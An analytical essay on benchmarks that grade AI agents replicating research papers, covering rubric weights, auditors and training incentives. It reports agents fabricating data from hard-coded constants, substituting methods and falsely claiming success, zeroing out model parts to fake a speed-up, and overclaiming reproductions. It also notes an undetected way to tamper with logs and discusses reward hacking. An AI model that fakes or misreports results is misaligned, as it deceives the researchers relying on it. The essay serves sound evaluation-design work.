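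PRBench also reports an end-to-end rate, the share of tasks on which an agent scores above 0.9 on every dimension. It was zero for every agent, lower than the 0.5% of fully correct experiments on EXP-Bench. Codex's average didn't make this inevitable, since a mean data score of 21 over 30 tasks leaves room for up to six tasks with data scores above 0.9. But with only 30 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of nearly 10% could still have had no complete successes.

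An all-or-nothing rate can also hide near misses. In *PHYRD* (2026), five models answered 63 theoretical-physics problems drawn from published research. They got 80% to 88% of the subquestions right but only 49% to 68% of the whole problems, and 78 of the 133 incomplete answers missed just one subquestion. PRBench's data scores are low, so probably few of its attempts came that close.

### Wrong numbers from plausible programs

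In one condensed-matter task, an agent wrote a program to calculate a material's susceptibility, which is how strongly the material responds to an outside field. The program's overall structure was right, but the agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of minus one, in one part of the formula. Every value in the output array became "not a number", and the agent could not replicate the figure.

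A physicist who spotted the error in that program could fix it in a minute, and a rubric made mostly of code requirements would probably deduct very little for it. PRBench gives no credit for that data, just as if the agent had submitted nothing. This is harsh if the score is meant to measure how much work remains, but right if it is meant to measure whether anyone could use the output.

Most of the errors were harder to notice because the programs ran to the end and produced believable numbers. In a task on shaping laser pulses, an agent omitted a reordering step before a Fourier transform. This shifted the reconstructed pulse by 500 femtoseconds, almost entirely out of the time window the task asked for. In a nuclear-physics task, an agent replaced a full set of self-consistent equations with a textbook model of one particle in a fixed potential. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were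 reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV.

The agents almost never traced a strange result to its cause, and some invented data instead. One had to implement the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for simulating many interacting quantum particles that refines its answer by sweeping repeatedly across the system. The agent's code had functions for every stage, but the refinement stage only repeated the warm-up. Its plotting scripts did not use the simulation's results and drew decay curves from hard-coded constants. The files had the right format, but some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

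Visible scaffolding of this kind can earn credit for completeness and method, and perhaps some for code. If the invented numbers are wrong, checking them against the reference data keeps it from earning much more. But an agent that fabricates more carefully could read values off the figures in the paper it receives. PRBench's only protection against that is the grading agent, which has instructions to look for fabricated output.

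The models in the table are now well out of date, and the set-up may have lowered their scores. *ai is bad at physics*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bare prompts and the lack of agents that check each other's work, and calls for a rerun with stronger models. Agents have become better at turning equations into code. In *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote correct simulations for all 50 tasks, in an hour or less per task. However, GPUPhysBench's prompts specify the numerical method, the boundary conditions and when to stop iterating, while PRBench's papers leave some of these choices to the reader.

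Agents still seem to be weak at checking their work. You et al. reviewed 143 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra and found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of them. Typically, the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result itself, so the test could not expose the mistake. *PAPERBENCHX* likewise found that recent agents often build plausible models and run the simulations but are weakest at validation.

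### Rescoring the same attempts

Because PRBench publishes a score for each dimension, anyone can recalculate the table with other weights. The "swapped" column below weights code at 60% and data at 30%, which is closer to PaperBench's balance. Ranks are in brackets.

| Agent | Published weights | Equal weights | Code and data swapped | Data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 34.0 (1) | 58.5 (1) | 40.6 (1) | 21.0 (1) |
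| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 28.5 (2) | 53.5 (2) | 34.5 (2) | 16.0 (2) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.6 (3) | 44.0 (3) | 23.7 (3) | 11.4 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.5 (4) | 43.9 (4) | 21.6 (4) | 8.9 (6) |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 18.0 (5) | 42.0 (5) | 19.9 (6) | 10.0 (5) |
| GLM-5 | 17.9 (6) | 36.7 (6) | 20.3 (5) | 10.6 (4) |

The best agent's score for the same work ranges from 21 to 58.5, depending on how it is calculated. Equal weights raise its published score by 24.5 points to 58.5. All of that gain comes from method understanding and completeness, since code and data both lose weight. A reader who saw only the higher score might conclude that the agent had replicated more than half of the physics.

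The ranks change much less. Codex beats every other agent on all four dimensions, so it ranks first under any weights. GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode beats all the remaining agents on all four, so it always ranks second. Weights can change the order of two agents only when each beats the other on some dimension. DeepSeek V3.2 describes methods better than GLM-5 and hands in more of what the task asks for, but its data are less accurate. Under the published weights, DeepSeek V3.2 ranks fourth and GLM-5 last, and they swap places when only data accuracy counts.

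This happens at weights not far from the published ones. If the other three dimensions keep their present proportions, GLM-5 overtakes MiniMax 2.7 when data reaches about 65% of the weight, and DeepSeek at about 71%. This is not strong evidence about which model is better, because GLM-5 leads on data by 1.7 points, and scoring 51 points higher on just one of the 30 tasks would produce that lead.

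This exercise rescores finished attempts, so it can show how weights change a ranking but not how they would change behaviour. Agents trained on other weights might have divided their time differently.

### Making correct numbers a condition

Instead of giving numbers a large weight, a benchmark can refuse all credit without them. You and colleagues do this in *FrontierPhysics*, whose 56 tasks come from physicists' own projects. Unlike PRBench, it gives the agent no paper to follow. A program checks the numerical output, and a reviewing agent grades the accompanying manuscript. Some of the manuscript criteria are "blockers", which the attempt must meet. The others each receive a mark s of 0, 1 or 2 and have a weight w:

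score = 100 × Σ(w × s) / (2 × Σw) if the numbers and every blocker pass, and 0 otherwise

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average score of 26.0. Its numerical results passed in 45.8% of attempts, but it also cleared the blockers in only 27.4%. Attempts that passed both checks therefore averaged about 95 out of 100 (26.0 / 0.274). The gate determines almost the whole score. If every passing attempt had earned full marks, the average would have been 27.4, so partial credit lowered it by only 1.4 points.

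The blockers also change the agents' ranking, so correct numbers evidently don't guarantee sound research as the task authors define it. Gemini 4 Argon ranks fifth of 26 configurations on numbers alone, with 31.5%, and ninth once the blockers apply, with 8.3%.

As on EXP-Bench, a strict pass rule means that a few grading errors can change the pass rate substantially. Physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts and found nine that had been wrongly graded as failures. Correcting those nine raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

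### How sensitive are scores to their weights?

The people who set weights by hand seldom test how much depends on them. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) did so for *ARA*, a system that judges from a paper's text alone whether someone could rebuild the work. A language model maps the paper as a network that runs from data sources through methods and experiments to results. *ARA* then gives the paper a content score for how fully it describes each step and a structural score for how well the steps connect, both from 0 to 1. The final score is their geometric mean:

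R = √(content × structure)

A paper with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a geometric mean of 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Riehl and colleagues chose the geometric mean to prevent a high score from making up for a low one, although it only reduces this effect unless one of the scores is zero. A geometric mean of the best PRBench agent's four average scores, using the published weights, would be 29.9 instead of 34.0. Calculating it for each task and then averaging could lower that figure but not raise it.

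The content and structural scores are themselves weighted averages, and the test varied those weights across thousands of assessments:

| Change to the weights | Typical change in score (0 to 1) | Rank correlation with the original order |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.014 (mean) | 0.95 |
| Methods and experiments removed | 0.056 (mean) | 0.89 |
| Use of the listed data sources removed | 0.043 (mean) | 0.84 |
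| Random, roughly ±0.05 | 0.024 (median) | 0.95 on average, 0.82 at worst |
| Random, wider | 0.052 (median) | 0.89 on average, 0.55 at worst |

Riehl and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds under every realistic change, with a correlation of at least 0.95. But in their own results, the modest random changes lowered the correlation to 0.82 in the worst of 200 draws, and one paper's score moved by 0.52 when they removed methods and experiments.

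*ARA*'s stability under equal weights is largely due to its original weights being nearly equal. Its content weights are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so equalizing them shifts only about 7% of the total, and equalizing its structural weights shifts 10%. Equalizing PRBench's weights shifts 40% and raises the best agent's score by 24.5 points out of 100, compared with an average change of 1.4 points on the same scale for *ARA*. A rubric with uneven weights therefore needs its own test of how much reweighting changes its scores.

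### Separate scores for readiness and outcome

A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. *ReproScore* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026), which assesses research code that scientists have published, is a clear example. Its readiness score combines 26 checks that don't require running the code, such as whether the repository lists its software versions, links to its data and explains how to start the program. The checks fall into five groups, with weights from 10% to 30%.

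Samuel and colleagues scored 423 repositories of Python notebooks from biomedical papers, for which an earlier study had recorded whether the code ran and, if it didn't, why. Changing the weight of any group of checks by up to half barely altered the ranking (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings, stayed at 0.911 or above). But a randomly chosen repository that ran outscored a randomly chosen one that failed only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The figure for the spatial-biology rubric of Diks and colleagues was 79%. Samuel and colleagues then tried 126 combinations of weights, the best of which reached 58%. Choosing better weights can't make up for checks that contain so little information about whether code runs.

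One repository had fixed software versions, archived data and a well-organised description. It scored 54 for readiness but failed during installation because two of its dependencies conflicted. Another scored 14 but ran, because the packages it needed and never listed happened to work together. On average, repositories that failed at installation scored higher for describing their software environment (22.8) than those that ran (10.3).

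The readiness checks are still useful for diagnosis. If a repository fails despite having a detailed list of versions, those versions probably conflict, and if it has no list, it is probably missing a package or its data. *ReproScore* therefore reports readiness separately from a second score for outcome, which is based on whether the software installs, runs and gives the same output twice.

These were scientists' repositories, and the checks test whether files are present more than whether the code is correct. A judge that reads an agent's implementation closely should do better than 54%. Separate scores are useful whatever that figure is, because a reader who has both can see when a run failed despite good preparation.

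*ReproScore* can also combine its readiness and outcome scores into one number, with outcome counting for at most 70%. At that maximum, a repository with a readiness score of 54 that failed every execution test would still get about 16 out of 100. Samuel and colleagues describe the combined score as a design proposal and have not yet tested it against independent runs.

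## RECLAIM: one target result and penalties that cancel credit

RECLAIM selects a single result from a paper before any agent starts and scores each attempt on that result from 0 to 10. Nearly all of the partial credit is for experiments that the agent ran. If the agent copied or made up the number it reports, the score is zero.

Submission A from the earlier example, which has all the code but no runs, would probably score 1. Submission B, which fully replicates half of the paper, would score at least 8 if the chosen result is in that half, and 1 or 2 if it isn't.

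In 2026, four agents each tried all 100 papers, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. On the 33 papers that came with code but no trained model, the two strongest agents reached at least partial success more than twice as often as the weakest one, but each fully succeeded on only four more papers than the weakest did.

### One result from each paper

Salunkhe and colleagues built RECLAIM from papers published at NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they picked the cheapest experiment that supports the central claim and recorded the value the authors report for it. An attempt succeeds if the agent matches that value in an experiment it ran itself, within the authors' stated tolerance or within 5% if they state none.

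SharpZO, for example, is a method for adapting a vision-language model to a new task without the backward passes that training normally requires. The target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, so with a 5% tolerance a result from about 75% to 83% would pass. The experiment should take about four minutes on an H100 GPU, and the agent has a time limit of eight hours. The limit for other papers is 32 or 96 hours.

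Sixty-two of the targets are specific values like this one. Another 21 require the method to beat a baseline, and 14 require it to clear a threshold.

The agent receives the paper, links to whatever the authors released, and the value to match. It has to work out the configuration of the experiment from the paper. The authors' releases determine the difficulty tier:

| Tier | Papers | What the authors released | What the agent has to do |
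|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 34 | Code, data and trained weights | Run or evaluate the released model |
| Retrain | 33 | Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it |
| Reimplement | 33 | No code, but the data are public | Write the code from the paper |

RECLAIM calls success in any tier a reproduction, although only the Reimplement tier requires replication, as PaperBench does. The code that PaperBench withholds was already public, so it may be in a model's training data. This is less likely in the Reimplement tier, where the authors released no code.

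With a single target, an agent can't make up for a missed result by meeting easier requirements. But the rest of the paper goes untested, and matching one number can be weak evidence even for the claim that number is meant to support. For example, one target comes from a paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a change to a normalisation step in language models. The paper reports a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. The difference is under 4%, so a model without the change could also score within 5% of the target.

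DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the four agents, got 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. The attempt scored 8 and counts as a reproduction, even though the improvement shrank from 0.97 to 0.14 and the model without the change came closer to the target.

### The scale from 0 to 10

| Score | Verdict | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reproduced | Ran the right experiment faithfully and met the target, with a fixed seed or an average over runs if the result involves chance |
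| 9 | Reproduced | The same, but with a single unseeded run |
| 8 | Reproduced | Met the target with minor caveats |
| 7 | Partial | Ran the authors' pipeline and just missed the target, met it with an unresolved deviation, or met all but one part of the claim |
| 6 | Partial | Measured the right quantity but clearly missed the target, or matched a closely related result because the target was badly specified |
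| 5 | Not reproduced | Rebuilt a missing evaluation procedure in good faith, ran all of it and got a different result |
| 4 | Not reproduced | Ran something substantially different, too small, or never checked against the paper |
| 3 | Not reproduced | Had the right experiment under way but ran out of resources before getting a number |
| 2 | Not reproduced | Ran code that failed early, or attempted the wrong task |
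| 1 | Unverifiable | Left no evidence of running anything, or too little to grade |
| 0 | Disqualified | Faked, copied or substituted the result, or reported a verdict that its own evidence contradicts |

Partial success therefore starts at 6 and reproduction at 8. An agent that honestly reports a crash scores 2, while one that invents a success scores 0. An agent earns nothing for reporting that it couldn't find a file, because people had already checked that the necessary files were available.

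The levels rank attempts but don't measure how far apart they are, so average scores can be misleading. Two weak attempts that each score 4 have the same average as one reproduction that scores 8 and one disqualified attempt that scores 0.

### Tracing each number to its run

Every agent finishes by writing a report that lists its measurements and the files they came from. The auditor, a judge running on Claude Sonnet 5, treats the report's contents as unproven claims. It looks for the command that produced each number and checks that the command used the right data, scale and procedure. If the logs are inconclusive, the auditor writes its own scoring script and recomputes the number from the agent's saved outputs.

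For Toto, a forecasting model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 reported an error score of 0.617, the same as the paper's. The auditor reran the paper's final calculation on the agent's raw predictions and got the same value. The auditor never reruns the experiment, so its check depends on what the agent saved.

The auditor records each violation and its severity, and one serious violation sets the score to zero. Serious violations include copying a number from the paper, hard-coding a value, reporting an easier quantity in place of the target, and using a benchmark answer that the agent looked up. A short program enforces the zero even if the auditor awarded more. The program also cuts any score of 6 or above to 1 if the auditor found no evidence that the code ran. EXP-Bench's monitor discards attempts with fake data, but it reads only the log of the agent's work.

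The auditor disqualified 55 attempts. In one, Muse Spark had to train a compressed image classifier with a new optimisation method and reach 79.01% accuracy. The classifier barely learned with Muse Spark's version of the method, so Muse Spark switched to a standard optimiser, reached 89.26%, and reported that it had reproduced the result. A grader that checked only accuracy against the target would have passed this attempt.

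In another, MiniMax-M2.7 had to match a speed-up from replacing parts of a language model with an approximation that takes less compute. The faithful version was too slow, so the agent made those parts return zeros, which takes even less compute.

A score of zero deters cheating less when the agent has less to lose. Suppose a fake result earns 8 if the auditor misses it and 0 if the auditor catches it. An agent that would honestly score 6 gains from faking, on average, only if its chance of escaping detection is above 75%, but one that would honestly score 2 needs only a chance above 25%. The penalty is weakest for failing attempts, where faking is probably also most tempting. A training reward might need a score below zero for serious violations.

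An agent could also tamper with the evidence. The folder that holds the command log is writable, and RECLAIM has no check that would detect an edit.

### Checking the auditor

The auditor is sometimes too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the released version of CQ-DINO, an object detector, and got an average precision of 46.3%, the same as in the paper. The attempt scored 4 because the benchmark's target description refers to a training run of 24 passes through the data.

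That grade looks wrong. The agent never saw this description, and its instructions were to evaluate a released model rather than retrain it when that model's score is the paper's headline result. Salunkhe and colleagues also estimated that the experiment needs only 0.64 GPU-hours, which is almost certainly too little for the training run.

To measure how often the auditor is wrong, three people graded all 396 attempts that started, one person per attempt, without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their grades, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82. If the graders and the auditor each passed 73 attempts, they agreed on about 60 of them, and each passed about 13 that the other rejected.

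Errors of that size would barely change the overall success rate if they balanced out, but they could easily reorder agents within a tier, where the gap is often only a few papers. With one person per attempt, nobody knows how often two people would disagree.

### How many papers the agents reproduced

Each agent made one attempt per paper. The table gives the share of papers reproduced and the mean score in each tier.

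| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | Mean score: Run | Mean score: Retrain | Mean score: Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 5.29 | 5.45 | 4.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 5.47 | 5.85 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 3.91 | 3.58 | 3.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 3.09 | 3.30 | 2.70 |

The best rates are 41%, 27% and 15%. Every agent did worst in the Reimplement tier, where it had to write the code itself. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, which works out to about $66 per successful reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates don't show what the strongest agents can do.

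The four agents claimed 128 reproductions in total, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. Ranking the agents by their own claims would put the least successful well ahead of the most successful.

### Partial success rose faster than full success

In the Retrain tier, MiniMax reached at least partial success on 27% of papers, DeepSeek on 67% and Muse Spark on 70%. Full success rates varied less, from 15% for MiniMax to 27% for both DeepSeek and Muse Spark. DeepSeek reached at least partial success on 13 more papers than MiniMax but full success on only four more.

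Salunkhe and colleagues see the higher partial rate as evidence of an emerging ability to complete a reproduction. This view has some support, since a score of 6 normally means that the agent ran the right measurement, much more than PaperBench requires for code credit. But the stronger agents were no better at turning partial success into full success. MiniMax reproduced 5 of the 9 papers on which it scored at least 6, DeepSeek 9 of 22, and Muse Spark 9 of 23.

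These numbers are small, and the stronger agents probably got partway on harder papers. Even so, the jump from 27% to 67% reflects getting the right experiment to run more than getting the right answer.

The mean score can be higher even when the success rate is lower. DeepSeek's mean rose slightly from the Run tier to the Retrain tier, while its success rate fell from 41% to 27%. In the Run tier, Muse Spark had a higher mean than DeepSeek, although it reproduced nine papers and DeepSeek reproduced 14.

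These differences could be chance, but the types of failure suggest that a tier can have a higher average because its failures lose less credit. Across all four agents, 28% of Retrain attempts ran the right pipeline but missed the target, compared with 18% of Run attempts. The Run tier had twice as many attempts that measured the wrong released model or dataset, a mistake that can result in a score of zero.

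A partial score may also be correct. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same hardware, so the cause could be the agent, random variation or an error in the paper.

MiniMax, for instance, ran the original code for SemCoT, a reasoning method, and got 39% accuracy, while the paper reports about 46%. It reported the shortfall and scored 6. If the paper's figure is wrong, this was a successful test of the claim with a negative result, but the scale cannot give it full marks.

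### Stopping with most of the budget left

Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. Over all 400 attempts, the agents spent 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available to them, or 18.5%. Some of this gap only reflects generous budgets, as with SharpZO's eight hours for a four-minute experiment. Averaging the published estimate of what each experiment needs gives a fairer comparison:

| Budget per paper | Papers | Average estimated need | Average spent | Mean score |
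|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 59 | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 4.80 |
| 32 hours | 29 | 14.7 hours | 8.2 hours | 3.55 |
| 96 hours | 12 | 53.9 hours | 6.0 hours | 2.54 |

The agents spent about twice the estimate on the shortest experiments but only a ninth of it on the longest, where one attempt in 48 succeeded. The estimates are rough, since the papers directly supported only 20 of the 100, but they would have to be far off to explain a gap that large. Most attempts at the longest experiments therefore probably never ran them in full.

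A larger budget wouldn't fix this, and many attempts had gone wrong before the main run. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing a version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

In one of these, MiniMax had to reach 65.9% accuracy with a method that builds on a simpler baseline. The paper reports 61.4% for the baseline, but MiniMax's copy reached only 54.21%. MiniMax kept building on that copy and finished at 40.82%. The obvious next step would have been to fix the baseline first, since MiniMax had already done the run that showed the shortfall.

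### Hiding the answer from the agent

RECLAIM needs its provenance checks partly because the agent knows which number it should get. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) instead hid the results of 48 social-science papers, all of which other researchers had already reproduced. They gave each agent the original data, a description of the methods, and the paper's tables with every cell blank. The agent never saw the paper, its code or its results. In early versions of the study, agents that could see the results often copied them.

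A program compares each number with the original and grades it. An A means the number is within 2% of the original, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. An E means it is further off or has the wrong sign, and an F means it is missing. The program averages these grades for each table and then for each paper.

Kohler and colleagues also ran two audits. The first searched for signs that an agent had opened forbidden files or websites. The researchers inspected suspicious runs and repeated any with a leak. The second, a hard-coding audit, looked for results that an agent had typed into its script instead of calculating them from the data.

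Hard-coding results helps an agent much less here than in RECLAIM. A RECLAIM agent knows the target and can type in exactly the right value, so only an audit can stop it from earning full credit. Here the agent has a blank table and must guess, and a guess will rarely fall within 20% of the original.

The exception is an agent that remembers the results from training. To test for this, Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' knowledge cut-off with five published after it. They found no significant difference, though ten papers are too few to rule one out.

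The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, and more than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the original. These figures leave out missing coefficients, which favours agents that skip difficult ones. When Kohler and colleagues counted missing results in the papers' grades, a different agent ranked first.

The partial grades can also hide serious mistakes. One paper didn't say which code in its data stood for Democrats. Claude Code chose the wrong one, so it analyzed the wrong party, but it still got a C for the table. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode chose the right one and got a B, only one grade higher.

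### Letting agents set their own targets

RECLAIM fixes the target and tolerance in advance, whereas the Paper-replication workflow in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) leaves both to the agent. The agent turns the replicated paper's claims into a list of targets and writes an acceptance rule for each before judging its output.

A program then checks the records to confirm that each target has a successful run, a link from the output to the code and the relevant part of the paper, a comparison with the paper's result, and a place in the final report. The program also compares file fingerprints to catch figures copied from the paper. The agent can't mark the work as complete until every target has passed.

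Hans and Bilionis ran GPT-5.4 three times on each of four papers. Across the 12 runs, the agent met all 158 targets it set, but this result is hard to interpret because the agent chose both the questions and the pass marks. The three runs on one paper produced 8, 8 and 25 targets. For two other papers, all three runs used the same type of acceptance rule for only about half of the claims.

Hans and Bilionis therefore checked the numbers against fixed limits, mostly taken from the accuracy reported in the papers. Of 39 results, 37 were within their limits. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%, yet both counted as matched under the agent's own rules. Accuracy also varied widely among the results that passed, with three runs estimating the same coefficient with errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%.

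Getting 37 of 39 right is still impressive, and the records make it much easier to see how the agent got each number. The papers describe well-known methods, some from 2016 and 2017, so the model had probably seen similar code in training.

But the share of targets met would make a poor training reward. All 12 runs scored 100%, so GRPO would have had no differences in reward to learn from. If some runs had fallen short, training could have raised the score by teaching the agent to write looser acceptance rules.

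## How weights shift an agent's effort: a worked model

Rubric weights can change an agent's behaviour in three ways. The agent may see the rubric and plan its time around it, training may reward the score, or developers may keep whichever version of the agent scores highest. Hiding the rubric from the agent prevents only the first.

Simple arithmetic shows that, under plausible assumptions, an hour of debugging earns more credit than an hour of coding only if results carry several times the weight of code. In GRPO training, the weight on code makes no difference when none of the attempts gets a result.

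### Seeing the rubric, training on it, selecting by it

PaperBench hides its rubric from agents, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* also hides the judge's rubric during training to keep the model from gaming the criteria. This helps, but training still makes attempts similar to high-scoring ones more likely, even when the model can't see the rubric.

Showing an agent the rubric would reveal how much each part counts and often what the right answer is. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, had a language model compare PaperBench's requirements with the papers they came from, and it judged only 45.4% of the requirements to be fully specified in the paper. An agent with the rubric would therefore learn settings missing from the paper as well as the weights.

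The main experiment by Liu, Pei and colleagues comes close to testing this, though its purpose was to find out whether a structured package of a paper's claims, code and settings is more useful to an agent than the paper and its GitHub repository. They compiled the packages from the paper, the repository and PaperBench's rubric, then graded agents on requirements from the same rubric. Agents scored 64.4% with the package and 57.4% with the paper and repository. Some of that gain could come from better organisation and some from details that only the rubric contained. The experiment doesn't show how weights affect agents. Testing that would mean giving two agents the same requirements with different weights, and nobody seems to have done so for replication.

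Work that satisfies one rubric may do only moderately well on another. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) altered responses from GPT-5.6-Terra so that they passed or failed one rubric, and counted how many criteria changed on a second rubric for the same task. The study's four measures of how well generated rubrics match expert ones were all between 0.3 and 0.75, where 1 is best.

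A rubric can also influence a model that never receives it. *PaperGym* (2026) trains models to write research plans and gives the rubric only to a teacher model. The trained model scored 14.16 on innovation and 10.45 on design with this teacher, compared with 13.08 and 9.57 when the teacher received a reference answer instead.

Developers can select a set-up by its score without training the agent. Zhou and colleagues, for example, chose four rounds of revision for RePro because that number gave the best Code-Dev score. *HEPTABench* (2026), a set of particle-physics tasks for agents, shows how such a choice can depend on the weights even when the agent's work is the same. It compared two set-ups, called core and domain, on four systems. The domain set-up had the higher average for all four, and still did when the seven scored stages had equal weight. But when only two of the stages counted,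 GPT-5.6 scored higher with the core set-up (0.836) than with the domain one (0.808).

### A budget of hours

The rates in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an hour of coding meets 5% of a rubric's code requirements, by weight, and an hour of running and debugging meets 2% of its results requirements. If code has weight c and results have weight r, the first hour earns 0.05c and the second earns 0.02r. Running the code pays better only if

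r > 2.5c

If the rubric has no other requirements, results would need more than 71% of the total weight for an hour spent on them to earn more than an hour of coding. PRBench gives data accuracy twice the weight of code. At these rates, coding would still earn more, at 1.5 points an hour compared with 1.2 for results.

Execution requirements narrow the gap, because a run can earn credit before its results match. Suppose the hour of running also meets 3% of the execution requirements, and the rubric gives 50% of its weight to code and 25% each to execution and results. Running would then earn 1.25 points an hour, compared with 2.5 for coding.

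Experiments also involve waiting, and they often fail. If each hour of debugging comes with w hours of waiting, and has a probability p of producing anything that counts, running pays only if

r / c > 2.5 × (1 + w) / p

| Waiting per hour of debugging | Chance of success | Weight results need, relative to code | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5 times | 71% |
| None | 50% | 5 times | 83% |
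| 1 hour | 50% | 10 times | 91% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 40 times | 98% |

No rubric could reasonably use the weights in the bottom row. A better fix for the waiting is to let the agent write other code while an experiment runs, which removes the (1 + w) factor and lowers the bottom row from 40 times to 10 times.

With constant rates, the agent's best plan is to write all the code, which takes 20 hours, before it starts debugging. In practice, the easy code comes first. If each hour of coding meets 5% of the remaining requirements, an agent trying to maximise its score would stop writing code and switch to running it after about 39 hours when code has three times the weight of results, 18 hours when they have equal weight, and 4 hours when results have twice the weight of code.

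The model leaves out a lot. An agent can't debug code that doesn't exist, so it usually chooses between running one experiment and writing the next. The agent also has to know the rates, or learn them through training. Weights can't explain every case of neglected experiments either. On PaperBench, o1's score mostly levelled off after an hour, when debugging would have been worth trying under almost any weights.

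### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

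In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the employer can measure with some error, and higher-order thinking, which the employer can't measure at all. If the best outcome includes some of both, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one makes effort on the other more costly to the teacher, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly effort on each task becomes more costly as that effort increases. The denominator lowers the bonus when measurement is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (ρ).

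The subtraction makes the best bonus smaller when the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, because C₁₂ is then positive. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best bonus is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, with the example of a building contractor. Suppose the job is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the contractor will still do a certain amount of work and is willing to divide it as the customer asks. The fixed wage is therefore better, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

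Results are hard to achieve, but PaperBench's judge was most accurate when grading them. The judge is bad at telling whether code works when nobody runs it. The economic argument is therefore a reason to put less weight on code that a judge has only read, because time spent making code look complete competes with time spent checking it.

Good code can make debugging quicker, in which case C₁₂ is negative and the reward for code should be higher. GRPO has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because a model learns nothing from attempts that all get the same reward. Developers choosing between agents do have an equivalent, because they can leave a poorly measured score out of the decision.

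Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same economics to AI agents. They assume that an agent acts on a mixture of the evaluator's weights and the developer's true ones:

weight acted on = λ × evaluator's weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Only the second term applies to anything the evaluation doesn't measure. Wang and Huang prove that if effort is equally productive everywhere and has diminishing returns, the agent will spend too little of it on whatever isn't measured.

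An agent can also spend too little time on work that the rubric measures. Suppose a developer values code at 0.2 and results at 0.8, but the rubric weights them at 0.6 and 0.4. With λ at 0.5, the agent acts on weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If quality grows with the square root of the time spent, the agent spends 31% of its time on coding, compared with 6% under the developer's weights.

Wang and Huang divide the weight the agent acts on by the true weight and call the result a "distortion index", which in this example is 2 for code and 0.75 for results. They state that the agent always puts more effort into the work with the higher index, but this holds only if the true weights are equal. Here, code has the higher index but gets less than half of the time. The index is better read as a sign of which work gets too much effort. Their paper is purely theoretical, and using the index requires first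 estimating λ, for instance by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

### What GRPO does with the weights

A second example, also with invented numbers, shows what happens in training. Four attempts at one task earn code scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In the first case, none of them gets the result. In the second, only the fourth attempt gets it and earns full marks for results.

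| Attempt | Code score | Advantage if none gets the result | Reward with code 0.8, results 0.2 | Advantage | Reward with code 0.6, results 0.4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.64 | +1.53 | 0.48 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.48 | +0.24 | 0.36 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.32 | −1.04 | 0.24 | −1.46 |
| 4 (gets the result in the second case) | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.36 | −0.72 | 0.52 | +1.10 |

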